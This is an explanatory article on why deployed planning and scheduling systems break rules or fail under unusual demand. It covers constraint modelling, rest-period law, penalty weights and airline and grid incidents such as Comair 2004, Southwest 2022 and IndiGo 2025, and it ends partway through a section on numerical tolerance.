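# Rare constraint violations in deployed planning and scheduling systems

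## What does it mean for a planning system to fail in a rare case?

A planning or scheduling system, called a "planner" here whatever method it uses, is a program that assigns work to people or machines, such as which driver takes which bus, which nurse works which night, or which power station runs at which hour. Airlines, hospitals, water utilities and grid operators rely on planners. The plans must satisfy rules, some of which are law. A typical rule sets the minimum rest between two spells of work. Some planners satisfy every rule for months, then violate one or produce nothing usable on a day of "unusual demand", meaning a combination of workload, staffing and disruption that is rare in the records used to build and test the planner.

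### What goes in, what comes out, and which rules count

*Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes a fairly small planner that the water purification office of Suita, Japan, has used since May 2026. Its inputs are files of staff records (employment type, grade, dates of employment), public holidays, and fixed events such as leave and training. Its output is a spreadsheet roster and a checking sheet that lists anyone short of days off. The planner models the roster with yes-or-no variables, such as whether a person works on a given day, counts towards the headcount or goes to the branch office. For 14 staff and 245 days, the model had 20,968 variables and 51,897 linear constraints.

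*Simultaneous optimization of personalized integrated recovery for pilots and copilots* (Kasirzadeh, Soumis and colleagues, 2015) describes how airlines traditionally schedule pilots in stages. The planner first links flights into pairings, which are sequences of working days and overnight stops that begin and end at a crew base. It then combines pairings, holidays and rest periods into a monthly schedule for each pilot.

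A hard constraint is a rule that every acceptable plan must satisfy. A soft constraint is a preference that a plan may break at a cost in its score, and the penalty weight sets the size of that cost. In Suita at least one section chief must be on duty every day, which is hard; a second one is desirable, which is soft. Suenaga, Furuta and Ono (2025), in *A Study on Constraint Extraction and Exception Exclusion in Care Worker Scheduling*, put the distinction compactly. Let V(x) be 1 if plan x breaks a given constraint and 0 if it does not. The planner then has to

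minimise the sum of V(x) over all soft constraints, subject to V(x) = 0 for every hard constraint.

A legal plan, which the optimisation literature calls "feasible", satisfies every hard constraint. The best plan is the legal plan with the best score.

People decide which rules are hard. Kobayashi and colleagues worked with the office to separate hard constraints from soft ones, according to what the office regarded as mandatory. In the care home that Suenaga and colleagues studied, a day off after a night shift is a soft constraint, with a fallback pattern for when it proves difficult. Another employer might make the same day off a hard constraint. "Legal" can therefore mean either that a plan satisfies every hard constraint in the program or that it complies with the law. A plan can be legal in the first sense but not the second if a programmer leaves a rule out of the model or enters it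 wrongly.

### Two minimum rest periods

Article 3 of the European Union's Working Time Directive, *Directive 2003/88/EC* (2003), requires member states to ensure that every worker is entitled to 11 consecutive hours of rest in each 24-hour period. Articles 17 and 18 allow wide exceptions, for instance during a foreseeable surge in postal work or tourism, or when a worker changes shift and cannot take the full rest in between. Workers must normally get equivalent rest later. Article 20 exempts mobile workers, meaning the travelling staff of transport firms, from Article 3 and gives them a looser right to "adequate rest". Whether a nine-hour gap between shifts breaks the law can therefore depend on information the planner does not have. The law may also permit shorter rest during a surge, when the planner is most likely to run short of staff.

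The American rule for airline pilots is more precise about timing. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation *14 CFR 117.25* (2012), an airline may not schedule a pilot for flight duty without at least 10 consecutive hours of rest immediately beforehand. Those hours run from the pilot's release from duty and must include an opportunity for 8 hours of uninterrupted sleep. The rule applies to passenger operations, and cargo airlines may opt in. According to the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), the agency first proposed 9 hours, counted from the pilot's arrival at suitable accommodation. A programmer would need a different timestamp to implement that version, which would have been stricter than the final rule whenever the ride to the hotel took more than an hour.

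Rest rules take different forms inside planners as well. The model in *Enhancing Genetic Algorithms with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a timetabling case study with three eight-hour shifts a day, has a ban on one sequence of shifts:

x(e, d, night) + x(e, d+1, morning) ≤ 1

Each x is 1 if employee e works that shift on that day and 0 otherwise, so the two cannot both be 1. The model in *Adaptive large neighborhood search for a personnel task scheduling problem* (2023) instead sets a required rest time for each operator and enforces it between all of the operator's shifts. The ban on a sequence is simpler and weaker. On its own, it permits an afternoon shift followed by a morning one, which leaves eight hours between them if the three shifts run back to back.

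### Exact, heuristic and learned planners

The Suita planner passes its model to CP-SAT, an exact solver from Google. Given enough time, CP-SAT either finds the best legal plan and proves that no other is better, or proves that no legal plan exists. It returns different status codes for a legal plan and a provably best one. On the office's normal inputs, it found a roster and proved it the best in about 177 seconds on one personal computer.

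A planning system is not guaranteed to find a plan quickly. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes staff rostering as generally NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, although some versions without a particular class of constraints are easy. Many planners therefore use a heuristic, a fast method that usually finds a good plan but does not guarantee the best one, or sometimes even one that satisfies every constraint. For example, large neighbourhood search repeatedly removes part of a plan and rebuilds it to look for a better one.

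A learned planner makes decisions using a model trained on example problems. In practice, the model is often built into an older kind of algorithm. *Enhancing Genetic Algorithms with Graph Neural Networks* pairs a neural network with a genetic algorithm, a heuristic that makes new plans from old ones. *Neural Networked Assisted Tree Search for the Personnel Rostering Problem* (2020) combines a network with a search through a tree of possible rosters.

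The distinction between exact and heuristic methods is also loose. Kasirzadeh and colleagues repair pilots' schedules with column generation, which adds promising schedules to the problem a few at a time. They stop it early, once the cost has fallen by less than 0.001% over the last 25 rounds (10 rounds in two of their seven test cases). Stopping early may make the plan somewhat worse, but it should not make it illegal, because the model only picks from schedules that already satisfy each pilot's rules. For rare failures, this matters more than whether the method is called exact or heuristic, since a planner can satisfy every hard constraint without proving that its plan is the best.

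### Four outcomes under unusual demand

The planner may release an illegal plan, one that breaks a hard constraint. Sometimes the designers have provided for this. Suenaga and colleagues' scheduling method for care facilities gradually turns some hard constraints into soft ones when it finds no legal schedule, because, they note, facilities often have too few staff to meet all their rules at once. Managers make similar exceptions by hand. When Suenaga and colleagues infer a facility's rules from its old rosters, they leave out the short-staffed days, because on those days managers had assigned shifts they would otherwise avoid.

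The Suita planner has a second stage for the same purpose, which keeps the other hard constraints but allows fewer weekly days off than required. Kobayashi and colleagues tested it in a computer experiment by moving the monthly staff meeting from the third Thursday to the third Monday. No legal roster existed under the normal model, and the second stage produced a roster in which five people had one day off instead of two in the week of 20–26 September 2026. Nobody worked this roster. That week held three public holidays, and when the input files include them, the meeting moves to the Thursday, though Kobayashi and colleagues did not identify which constraints conflicted. The planner also lists such shortages, so staff can review its output as a draft with the violations marked, whereas an unmarked illegal plan would look like any other plan.

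A planner can also fail by producing no plan. In the same experiment, the solver took about 3.7 seconds to prove that no legal roster existed. A planner without a second stage would have stopped there. Even in Suita, the program ends without a new roster file if the headcounts, fixed leave and other remaining rules are incompatible. An empty result breaks no rest rule, but the shifts still have to start on time, so someone has to fill them by hand, probably in a hurry.

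**A crash or a timeout.** The program may crash or reach its time limit without producing a plan. In Suita the limit is 600 seconds for each call to the solver. To operators this can look just like the previous outcome, in which the solver proves that no legal plan can meet the demand, but a timeout leaves open whether such a plan exists. The Suita planner moves to its second stage in both cases, and also when the solver returns a status that signals a fault in the model itself. Kobayashi and colleagues warn against reading that status as a conflict among the office's requirements. After a timeout, the second stage could deliver a roster with too few days off even though a legal one exists, if it also stops before finishing its search.

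Events can make a legal plan illegal. A pilot whose duty ends at 22:00 and who must report at 08:10 has a planned rest of 10 hours and 10 minutes. The plan's slack, the margin by which it satisfies the rule, is ten minutes. If the pilot is released half an hour late, the rest shrinks to 9 hours and 40 minutes and the report time becomes illegal. In a legal letter, the FAA (2014) considered a subtler case with the same hours. The pilot is released on time, but something beyond his control, such as a fire alarm, disturbs his sleep, and at 00:10 he concludes that he cannot get his eight hours. The airline must then give him a new eight-hour sleep opportunity starting at 00:10. It ends at 08:10, when he is due to report, which leaves him no time to travel to the airport.

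Flight delays are common. Kasirzadeh and colleagues cite official figures for 2005 to 2013 in which, on average, 20.39% of scheduled flights ran late and airlines cancelled another 1.91%. Checking a schedule when it is released cannot catch delays that happen later. Repairing the crew schedules afterwards is a separate planning problem, because the planner changes only a few days but the whole month must still satisfy all the rules.

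### A depot with twelve drivers

In an invented example, a bus depot has twelve drivers and requires 11 hours of rest between shifts. The depot needs its own rule because the directive's 11 hours do not cover travelling transport staff. Six drivers finished a late shift at 23:00. The other six went home at 15:00 and now cover six early shifts that start at 07:00, so they have had 16 hours of rest, which leaves five hours of slack. The planner fills each early shift with whichever driver has been off longest, a policy the depot adopted to spread the work fairly.

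One morning a railway line closes and the depot needs drivers for eight early shifts. Rested drivers take six. The only other drivers available finished at 23:00, so they have had eight hours of rest, and the minimum is 11. Any schedule must either leave two shifts uncovered or have two drivers work without enough rest. What the planner does depends on whether its designers made coverage or minimum rest the hard constraint.

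| Rest of 11 hours | A driver for every shift | Result when eight early shifts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | No plan |
| Hard | Soft | A legal plan with two shifts uncovered |
| Soft | Hard | Two drivers work after 8 hours of rest |
| Soft | Soft | Depends on the penalty weights |

Real planners differ on this choice. Kasirzadeh and colleagues keep the pilots' rules hard and allow a flight to go without a crew, with a $10,000 penalty in the plan's score. The second stage in Suita instead fixes headcounts and keeps days off flexible. A planner whose rest rule is missing because of a programmer's oversight behaves like the third row of the table.

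Whether there is a problem depends on how the number of early shifts, E, compares with the number of rested drivers, R. Everyone can have a full rest as long as E is no larger than R. Once E exceeds R, exactly E − R shifts must go uncovered or to tired drivers. Eight early shifts cause no problem if eight drivers are rested, but if two rested drivers call in sick, six shifts produce the same shortage as eight would have with both drivers available.

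On an ordinary day, with six early shifts and six rested drivers, the planner produces the same roster with or without the rest rule. It picks the six drivers who have been off since 15:00, because they have been off longest. It would pick the same six if a programmer had typed 8 instead of 11 for the minimum hours of rest. A year of such days would produce 365 legal rosters, but they wouldn't show whether the program contains the rule, let alone whether the rule is correct. In optimisation terms, the constraint is non-binding on these days, meaning that removing it doesn't change the answer. The drivers are rested because staffing is adequate and the planner, for fairness, picks whoever has been off longest.

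If the planner drew six names at random from the twelve, a missing rule would almost certainly show up on the first morning, since only one of the 924 possible draws consists of the six rested drivers. Ordinary days don't test a rule when something else in the planner, such as this habit, already keeps it from breaking the rule.

An experiment in Suita comes close to this situation with real inputs. Kobayashi and colleagues solved the schedules for May to December one month at a time, carrying nothing over between months. The rule fixing the number of weekly days off was not applied in weeks that straddled two months, because neither month's model contained the whole week. All eight monthly runs still reached a proven optimum. In two of the six straddling weeks, some regular staff received three days off instead of two, with 16 cases in total. In the other four, nobody received an extra day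 off, although no constraint prevented it.

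## What has happened when scheduling systems met unusual conditions?

Failures in deployed systems are harder to study than computer experiments like the ones in Suita, because outsiders rarely see the program, its inputs or the plans it rejected. Airline failures are a partial exception, since passengers notice cancellations at once and regulators sometimes publish investigations. Five airline cases from 2004 to 2025 are documented well enough to examine.

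### Comair, December 2004

Comair, a regional subsidiary of Delta Air Lines based in Cincinnati, kept the schedules of its 1,800 pilots and 1,000 flight attendants in a program named TRACK, which also checked them against union contracts and federal limits on flight time and rest. A storm that began on 22 December 2004 covered the Cincinnati airport in ice and froze aircraft to the ground. Over three days Comair cancelled or delayed 91% of its flights, and its staff entered about 6,200 schedule changes. At about 10 p.m. on 24 December, as the airline was starting to recover, TRACK reached 32,000 transactions for the month and shut down.

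The official account comes from the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, Mead (2005), in *Review of December 2004 Holiday Air Travel Disruptions*. He found that the program had a fixed monthly limit and that neither Comair nor the vendor, SBS International, had known about it. His office relied heavily on the airlines' data and did not validate them, but a spokesman for Jeppesen, a sister company of SBS within Boeing, conceded to the trade publication Datamation that Comair's demands had exceeded the application's monthly limit. He still insisted that the storm was the cause.

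Comair had used TRACK since 1986. From January to November 2004, the program handled an average of about 25,800 transactions a month and never more than 30,000, which left a margin of at least 2,000. Mead's figures also suggest that the storm was only part of the cause. If 6,200 of the 32,000 transactions came from 22–24 December, staff had already entered about 25,800 in the first three weeks, as many as in an average full month. Unless they normally entered most of a month's transactions early, December would probably have come close to the limit even without the storm.

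Comair's paper backup had saved seven flights during a four-hour power cut in January 2004, but it could not support 1,100 flights a day, so management cancelled all flights on Christmas Day. CIO magazine's *Bound to Fail*, however, reports that there was no backup system. To restart TRACK, Comair and SBS rolled it back to 21 December and re-entered only the flights that had actually flown, which reduced the count to about 25,800. By then, crews and aircraft were in the wrong places, and full operations did not resume until 29 December. As a stopgap, SBS split the program into one module for pilots and another for flight attendants, each with its own limit of 32,000. According to CIO, Comair also began a daily report on the number of transactions.

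This was a crash, one of the four outcomes under unusual demand. Mead describes no illegal schedule, but when TRACK went down, Comair lost its schedules and its automatic check on rest hours. Seven other airlines had similar systems. SBS told Mead that none was in danger, because they all had fewer flights than Comair.

A popular explanation is that TRACK counted transactions in a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Outsiders inferred this from the size of the reported limit. The trade publication eWeek reported that people were discussing the idea in newsgroups, and Mead gives the limit as a round 32,000. Accounts of the program's age and name also differ. eWeek called it 32 years old and noted that other media referred to it as both "Track" and "Crew Check". Mead and the Jeppesen spokesman both call it Track and date it to 1986, which would make it 18 years old when it failed.

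### Southwest, December 2022

Over Thanksgiving 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled only about 70 of 26,000 flights. After disruptions, it usually reassigned crews with SkySolver, an off-the-shelf program that it had customised. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022), the airline said that SkySolver worked well in more typical disruptions and had helped it through recent hurricanes and snowstorms. But in the storm that began on 21 December, executives told the newspaper, the scale of the task overwhelmed the program, and crew schedulers had to search records by hand.

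Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, gave the US Senate a more detailed account in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. The storm closed most of the airline's operation at Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its flight crews begin and end their duties. Crews generally work three-day sequences of flights, so a crew stuck in Denver on the first day also leaves flights in other cities without a crew on the second and third. Southwest normally cancels flights in batches well before departure, but this time coordination between its control centres deteriorated, and staff cancelled flights one after another at short notice. Schedulers could not enter the changes fast enough, and the software could not reassign crews without up-to-date schedules.

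Watterson insisted that the software "didn't stop working", so his testimony and the executives' remarks to the newspaper describe two somewhat different problems. A planner can be too slow for a very large problem, or it can solve the wrong problem because its records of crew locations are out of date. A faster solver would help only with the first. Southwest seems to have had both, because Watterson also said the program needed new functions to deal with a large backlog of broken pairings. He assured senators that the SkySolver upgrade would be complete on 10 February 2023, Airline Weekly reported. The airline also improved the tools crews use to contact schedulers electronically, which should help with outdated records.

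Casey Murray, president of the pilots' union, told The Wall Street Journal that during the storm the system sent a pilot from Baltimore to Manchester, New Hampshire, as a passenger and back again the next day, without having him fly a plane. The assignment was wasteful, but nothing in the description makes it illegal. Murray told the Senate hearing that a "cascade" of factors, including the storm and outdated crew-tracking technology, had caused the cancellations, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Southwest official on december service meltdown*.

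On 26 December the airline gave up on repairing the schedule flight by flight. It cancelled two-thirds of its flights for the next three days, moved crews and aircraft into position, and returned to a normal schedule on 30 December.

The government's investigation did not settle what had gone wrong in the crew software. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023), Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. The department found only violations of consumer protection law: inadequate customer service, late or missing flight notices, and slow refunds. It also investigated whether Southwest's schedule was unrealistic but closed that inquiry without a finding. The technical explanation therefore rests on statements by company executives and union leaders, both of whom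 had an interest in how the disruption was portrayed.

Two years later the department did connect the software with the airline's performance. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) released Southwest from paying the last $11 million of the penalty, crediting it instead for spending $112.4 million on its operations control centre, including optimisers that help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. The department noted that over the first nine months of 2025 Southwest ranked third of ten large airlines both for punctuality and for the share of scheduled flights completed, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. Because those rankings are based on averages over mostly ordinary days, they are weak evidence of how the new optimisers would perform in another storm of that size.

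Southwest's program was running, but the airline did not get a usable plan from it in time to act, so the failure was in practice a timeout. Neither Watterson nor the department reported that any crew flew without the required rest.

### Delta, July 2024

Delta's crew-tracking program had a similar backlog in July 2024. On the 19th, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta's chief information officer, Rahul Samant, said the airline had the program running again by about 11 a.m. that day, but it could not catch up with the accumulated changes. Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its competitors recovered much sooner.

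Some plans that were legal when made became illegal because of the backlog. Crew members who reached the gate on time used up their permitted duty hours waiting for colleagues. Delta then had to cancel their flight, which left the crew and aircraft in the wrong place for the next day. CrowdStrike and Microsoft dispute Delta's explanation of its slow recovery and blame the airline's old infrastructure.

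### Air India, 2024–25

In the Air India case, by contrast, crews flew on schedules that broke the rules, and no wave of cancellations drew attention to them. On 20 June 2025 India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), ordered the airline to remove three officials from all crew scheduling work. Outlook Business' *DGCA Asks Air India to Remove Its 3 Officials* quotes the order. Air India had voluntarily disclosed that it had scheduled and flown crews despite lapses in licensing, rest and recency. (Recency rules require pilots to have flown recently enough to stay in practice.) A review found the breaches after the airline had replaced its crew and flight planning software, ARMS, with a system from the company CAE.

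The DGCA blamed "systemic failures in crew scheduling, compliance monitoring, and internal accountability", and it accused the three officials of involvement in "unauthorised and non-compliant crew pairings". It did not say that the old software lacked a rule or applied one wrongly. The word "unauthorised" suggests that people decided on these pairings. Staff who can override scheduling software, or enter a pairing by hand, can produce an illegal schedule even when every rule in the software is correct.

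The unusual event was the change of software, and the review that followed it exposed the breaches. There is no sign that the workload was unusual. Press accounts of the order don't give the number or dates of the breaches, so we can't tell whether they clustered on difficult days. According to Outlook India's *Systemic Failures In Crew Management, Compliance Monitoring And Internal Accountability*, the order also mentioned possible lapses beyond those it listed.

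In a spot check, the regulator also found that Air India's flights from Bengaluru to London on 16 and 17 May 2025 had both exceeded the 10-hour limit on flight time. It gave the airline seven days to explain why the regulator should not take action. *DGCA orders AI to remove 3 officials for rostering lapses* ("AI" here is Air India), a news agency report in The Week on 21 June, says that the airline accepted the order about the officials but had not yet commented on the two flights.

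Without the airline's explanation, it is hard to say which outcome those flights represent. If the airline planned them at more than 10 hours, it released an illegal plan. If it planned them within the limit but something such as a detour made them longer, a legal plan became illegal on the day. The same overrun on two consecutive days looks more like planning than bad luck, but two flights are little evidence.

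### IndiGo, December 2025

IndiGo's trouble began when India introduced stricter limits on pilots' duty hours in two phases, from 1 July and 1 November 2025. Naidu, the civil aviation minister, told Parliament in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo* that the airline had assured the government of full compliance and confirmed that it was ready for its winter schedule. In early December its rosters failed. It cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 between 3 and 5 December, stranding more than 300,000 passengers, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026). It operated only 706 flights on 5 December, but Naidu said it was back above 1,800 a few days later.

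A four-member committee appointed by the DGCA investigated, and Deccan Chronicle's *DGCA Slaps ₹22.2 cr Fine On IndiGo* gives the fullest account of its findings. The committee named the main causes as over-optimisation of operations, inadequate preparation for the new rules, and deficiencies in software support, management and operational control. It used "over-optimisation" to mean that the airline had concentrated on getting the most out of its crews and aircraft. IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximise duty periods, relied increasingly on extended duties, on moving crews as passengers and on swapping aircraft between flights, and left very little margin for recovery.

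The finding on software is hard to interpret because Deccan Chronicle does not say what was deficient, and News On AIR leaves software out of an otherwise almost identical list of causes. The program may have applied the new limits wrongly, or it may have applied them correctly and shown that too few pilots were available for the schedule. The committee was much more specific in its criticism of IndiGo's managers, finding that they had failed to identify flaws in the planning, keep sufficient buffers and put the revised rules into effect properly.

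On 6 December the DGCA exempted IndiGo from the restrictions on night duty until 10 February 2026. The airline had first left shifts uncovered, and the regulator then relaxed a fatigue rule so that the airline could cover more of them.

In January the DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees. Of this, 18 million was a one-off penalty for several violations of aviation requirements. The other 204 million was a daily penalty of 3 million rupees for 68 days of non-compliance with the new duty rules, according to the *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026) by IndiGo's parent company, InterGlobe Aviation. Those 68 days ran from 5 December to 10 February, almost exactly the period of the exemption. The DGCA apparently allowed the airline to break the night-duty rules and fined it for doing so. A program checking IndiGo's rosters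 in those weeks could have reported the same duty as permitted or as a violation, depending on which document its programmer had followed.

InterGlobe Aviation disclosed that the regulator, the DGCA, had warned several senior managers, including the chief operating officer, and directed the company to relieve the head of its operations control centre of his duties. The company also had to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the DGCA will release in stages as it verifies reforms.

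Hindustan Times' *IndiGo raises crew buffer and pilot-to-aircraft ratio* cites officials as saying that IndiGo's crew buffer, the pilot capacity beyond the minimum needed to fly the schedule, rose from zero in December to 3% in February. Standby crews, who cover for sickness and disruption, had risen to at least 15%. The number of crew sets, or complete pilot teams, rose from fewer than six per aircraft in December to 7.2 in February.

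According to government data from 8 December, IndiGo had 5,085 pilots and around 350 active aircraft, or about 7.3 pairs of pilots per aircraft. This is well above the "fewer than six" given for the same month. Pilots in training or on leave may explain part of the gap, as may an uneven split between captains and co-pilots. C. S. Randhawa, president of the Federation of Indian Pilots, told Hindustan Times that the airline had always had more than enough pilots. If he is right, the shortage came from how IndiGo rostered its pilots, not how many it employed. Aviation expert Mohan Ranganathan said the February ratio would be reassuring only if it held under the new rest rules.

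With no buffer, absences turn directly into cancellations. Mead's report includes an earlier example from the week of the Comair crash. On 24 December 2004, US Airways had 34 reserve flight attendants left in Philadelphia after covering its schedule, compared with 112 on the same date a year before. That day 53 flight attendants called in sick, leaving the airline 19 short. Its managers blamed the sick calls, but Mead found that the sickness rate was no higher than in 2003. With the previous year's reserves, the airline could have covered all 53 absences and had 59 people to spare. No software failed, and even a perfect planner would have been short of staff.

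IndiGo's collapse comes closest to the outcome in which no legal plan can meet the demand. The committee's published findings do not show whether or when the airline's software reported such a conflict.

### Why illegal plans seldom become public

In four of these cases, the visible damage was a collapse of service. Air India was the only case in which crews flew illegal schedules for some time without the public noticing. This four-to-one ratio is unreliable because collapses are easier to detect than illegal rosters. Passengers discover a collapse within hours, and government statistics count every cancelled flight. An illegal roster usually leads to a flight that departs on time with a tired pilot, and the public learns of it only if somebody compares the pilot's hours with the rule and tells someone outside the company.

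Spot checks alone would find very few violations. If an airline's planner produced ten illegal duties a year and inspectors checked one duty in a thousand at random, they would find one illegal duty every hundred years on average. An airline can check all its duties by computer, as some operators do after releasing their plans, but the public learns the results only if the airline or its regulator discloses them. Air India disclosed its breaches, and the order that made them public came eight days after one of its aircraft crashed at Ahmedabad, when the airline was under unusually close scrutiny.

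TRACK could easily have failed less visibly. If it had ignored every change after the 32,000th instead of shutting down, Comair's crew records would have been out of date on Christmas Day, and the rest check would have used the wrong hours. The airline would probably have cancelled fewer flights, and the inspector general might never have had a reason to investigate.

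## Why do conventional optimisers break rules only under unusual demand?

Comair's crew program worked until it hit a fixed limit that no other month of 2004 had reached. Conventional optimisers (exact or heuristic planners with no trained model) can fail in much the same pattern, but for reasons that are harder to see. Usually the defect is present every day but does no harm while there is plenty of rested staff, time or capacity.

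### Penalty weights

Many planners treat rules as charges. Instead of discarding every plan that breaks a rule, the planner minimises

C(x) + w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + …

Here C(x) is the ordinary cost of plan x, v₁(x) is the amount by which the plan breaks the first rule (zero if it satisfies the rule), and w₁ is that rule's penalty weight. Penalties let the planner return a plan in nearly every case, but a rule holds only while the penalty for breaking it exceeds the resulting saving in C(x).

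In the depot example, there are eight early shifts but only six rested drivers, so two shifts must either go uncovered or go to drivers with eight hours of rest. If the penalty is 1,500 for each breach of the rest rule and 1,000 for each uncovered shift, two breaches total 3,000 and two uncovered shifts total 2,000, so the planner leaves the shifts uncovered. If the manager then raises the penalty for an uncovered shift to 2,000, because passengers have no other way to travel while the railway is closed, two uncovered shifts total 4,000. The planner now assigns two tired drivers, although the rest rule and its penalty have not changed.

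On an ordinary day, the best plan fills every shift without breaking a rest rule, so the planner would produce the same roster whether the penalty weight for breaking one was 15 or 15,000.

The unit of the charge also matters. These two drivers are each three hours short of rest, so a programmer could also get 1,500 for each by charging 500 per missing hour. But the charge for a driver with ten hours of rest would then be only 500, less than the original 1,000 for an uncovered shift, so the planner would rule out the three-hour breach but allow the one-hour breach. If the charge were 500 times the square of the missing hours, it would be 5 for a driver who was six minutes short.

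The shadow price of a constraint is the saving from loosening it by one unit. In the depot, allowing one more breach saves the cost of one uncovered shift when drivers are short, and nothing otherwise. A problem is convex if the average of any two legal plans is also legal and costs no more than the average of their costs. In convex problems, the planner breaks the rule if the penalty weight is below the shadow price, and gives the same answer as it would under a hard constraint if the weight is above it. Rosters are not convex, because a driver cannot be split into fractions, so the designer has to compare whole plans. The planner will break a rule whenever some illegal plan saves more, relative to the best legal plan, than it adds in penalties.

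A weight that is high enough for one day may be too low for another. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023), in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming*, study this problem for controllers that solve a new optimisation at every time step. For any single input that has a legal solution, a large enough weight gives the same answer as hard constraints, but a fixed weight must be large enough for every such input. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, proposed a way to calculate a bound on the weight but considered it computationally heavy, because it involves listing every combination of constraints that could bind together. Falsone and colleagues also prove that, as the weight grows without limit, the controller finds the best legal solution if one exists, and otherwise minimises the total violation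 first and then the objective. Their proof covers convex quadratic problems, so it does not carry over directly to staff rosters.

### Penalties on the power grid

Grid operators publish their penalty weights, which makes power dispatch the clearest real example. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses a program to decide how much each power station should generate. According to ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025), the program minimises the cost of generation and reserves plus penalties for mismatches between supply and demand and for exceeding transmission line limits. It stops adjusting the power stations to balance supply and demand once that would cost more than the penalty, and the cap on the shadow price works the same way for lines. The standard caps run from $2,800 per megawatt on low-voltage lines to $5,251 for limits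 that apply with all equipment working. Most other limits guard against the overload that would follow if another piece of equipment failed, so exceeding one does not necessarily overload anything at that moment.

Whether a cap is high enough depends on which power stations are available. To relieve a line, the program lowers output at one station and raises it at another. With a $2,800 cap, if the two stations' effects on the line differ by 60%, the program will pay up to $1,680 per megawatt-hour for the swap. If they differ by only 2%, it has to move 50 megawatts to take one megawatt off the line, and it will pay only up to $56 per megawatt-hour. The program can therefore keep a line within its limit while a well-placed station is running, but exceed the same limit when that station is out of service. Justia's *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. FERC* (2023), a summary of an American court case about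 the grid operator PJM, gives extreme weather and a fire at a transmission station as examples of what can cause such scarcity.

A much higher weight could prevent these violations, but ERCOT's penalties also feed into electricity prices. ERCOT calculates that it would need a cap of $100,000 per megawatt to use power offered at $2,000 in the 2% case. That cap could add $50,000 per megawatt-hour to the price at some places on the grid. In the market that plans the following day, ERCOT does set penalties of $300,000 to $1,050,000 for transmission lines, because its rules require that plan to respect the limits.

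In a market notice, by contrast, PJM (2026) lowered the day-ahead penalty to $2,000 for six transmission-line constraints that had made it difficult to reach a valid solution. It had issued similar notices since November 2022. A high penalty discourages illegal plans, but it can also leave the operator without a usable plan.

Some of these violations are no longer rare. ERCOT treats a constraint as irresolvable if, for example, its program fails to resolve the violation for more than 20 hours in any 30 days. *Change to maximum shadow prices for constraints previously determined as irresolvable* (2025) lists nine such constraints for January 2026 and removes none from the previous list. The cap on a listed constraint's shadow price can never exceed the standard value, and four of the nine have a cap of $2,000. This makes sense as pricing, because a higher charge cannot produce relief that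 no available power station can provide. Staff must then protect the line another way, such as by rerouting power, starting more stations or preparing to cut off some customers.

### When time runs out

A heuristic often works through illegal plans on its way to a legal one. It might start with a roster that leaves some drivers short of rest, then swap shifts to reduce the penalties. If the search runs out of time, the best roster so far may still be illegal.

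Legal plans become hard to find well before none exist. Suppose a crude heuristic fills the depot's six early shifts by picking six of the twelve drivers at random, and repeats this until all six are rested. There are 924 possible selections.

| Rested drivers | Selections in which all six are rested | Average number of draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 28 | 33 |
| 7 | 7 | 132 |
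| 6 | 1 | 924 |
| 5 | 0 | No number is enough |

A time limit of 100 draws would almost always be enough to find a legal roster with ten rested drivers, but with six it would fail about nine times in ten, even though a legal roster exists. Real heuristics are far better than random draws, which ignore the depot's habit of picking whoever has been off longest. Still, losing a few rested drivers can make a time limit that seemed generous too short.

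Disruption also leaves the optimiser less time to search for a solution. *Problem Solving in Airline Operations* (2005), an INFORMS article from the crew-software vendor Carmen Systems, notes that a planning problem may take several hours of computing time and that real-time problems need different techniques. An airline repairing its schedule during a storm cannot wait that long, and its problem may be harder than the original one.

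The designer has to decide whether the program should return nothing at the deadline or return the least bad plan it has. Some solvers offer the second option as a standard feature. *Handling Challenging Models*, a presentation by the commercial solver maker Gurobi, describes a function that finds the solution with the smallest constraint violation. Gurobi recommends it for finding errors in the input data, but a scheduler could also use the result as an emergency roster, provided the program marks the breaches.

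None of the five airline cases clearly involved a heuristic that released an illegal plan at its deadline.

### Rest that crosses a boundary

Planners often divide a long schedule into weeks or months and solve each part separately. *Local and global constraint consistency in personnel rostering* criticises academic models for often considering one period in isolation, when real rosters span several dependent periods. If a driver finishes at 23:00 on Sunday and starts at 07:00 on Monday, the eight-hour rest is split between two weekly rosters. Each roster can then satisfy every rule in its own model even though the two together break the law.

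The Suita experiment with separate months showed the same gap for weekly days off. Although weekly planning puts one night in seven on a boundary, the error can stay hidden if the depot runs few buses on Sunday evenings, because hardly anyone finishes late enough for the Monday start to matter. A Sunday concert that requires seven late buses would expose it.

The simplest repair is to give the planner the previous week's final shifts as fixed inputs. It can then measure the rest before each Monday shift, but it cannot change Sunday's shifts. If seven of the twelve drivers worked late for the concert, only five are rested on Monday morning, and the depot needs six. No legal roster can then cover every shift in the second week, even though the first week's roster was legal. To avoid this, the planner has to account for shifts beyond the week it is planning, or keep enough drivers free on Sunday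 night to cover demand that is not yet known.

### Numerical tolerance

Computers store most fractions with a small rounding error, so solvers accept a constraint as satisfied if the plan comes close enough. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the solver's default tolerances as 0.000001 for ordinary constraints and 0.00001 for variables that must be whole numbers. These margins are usually harmless, but they become dangerous when the model multiplies them by a very large number.

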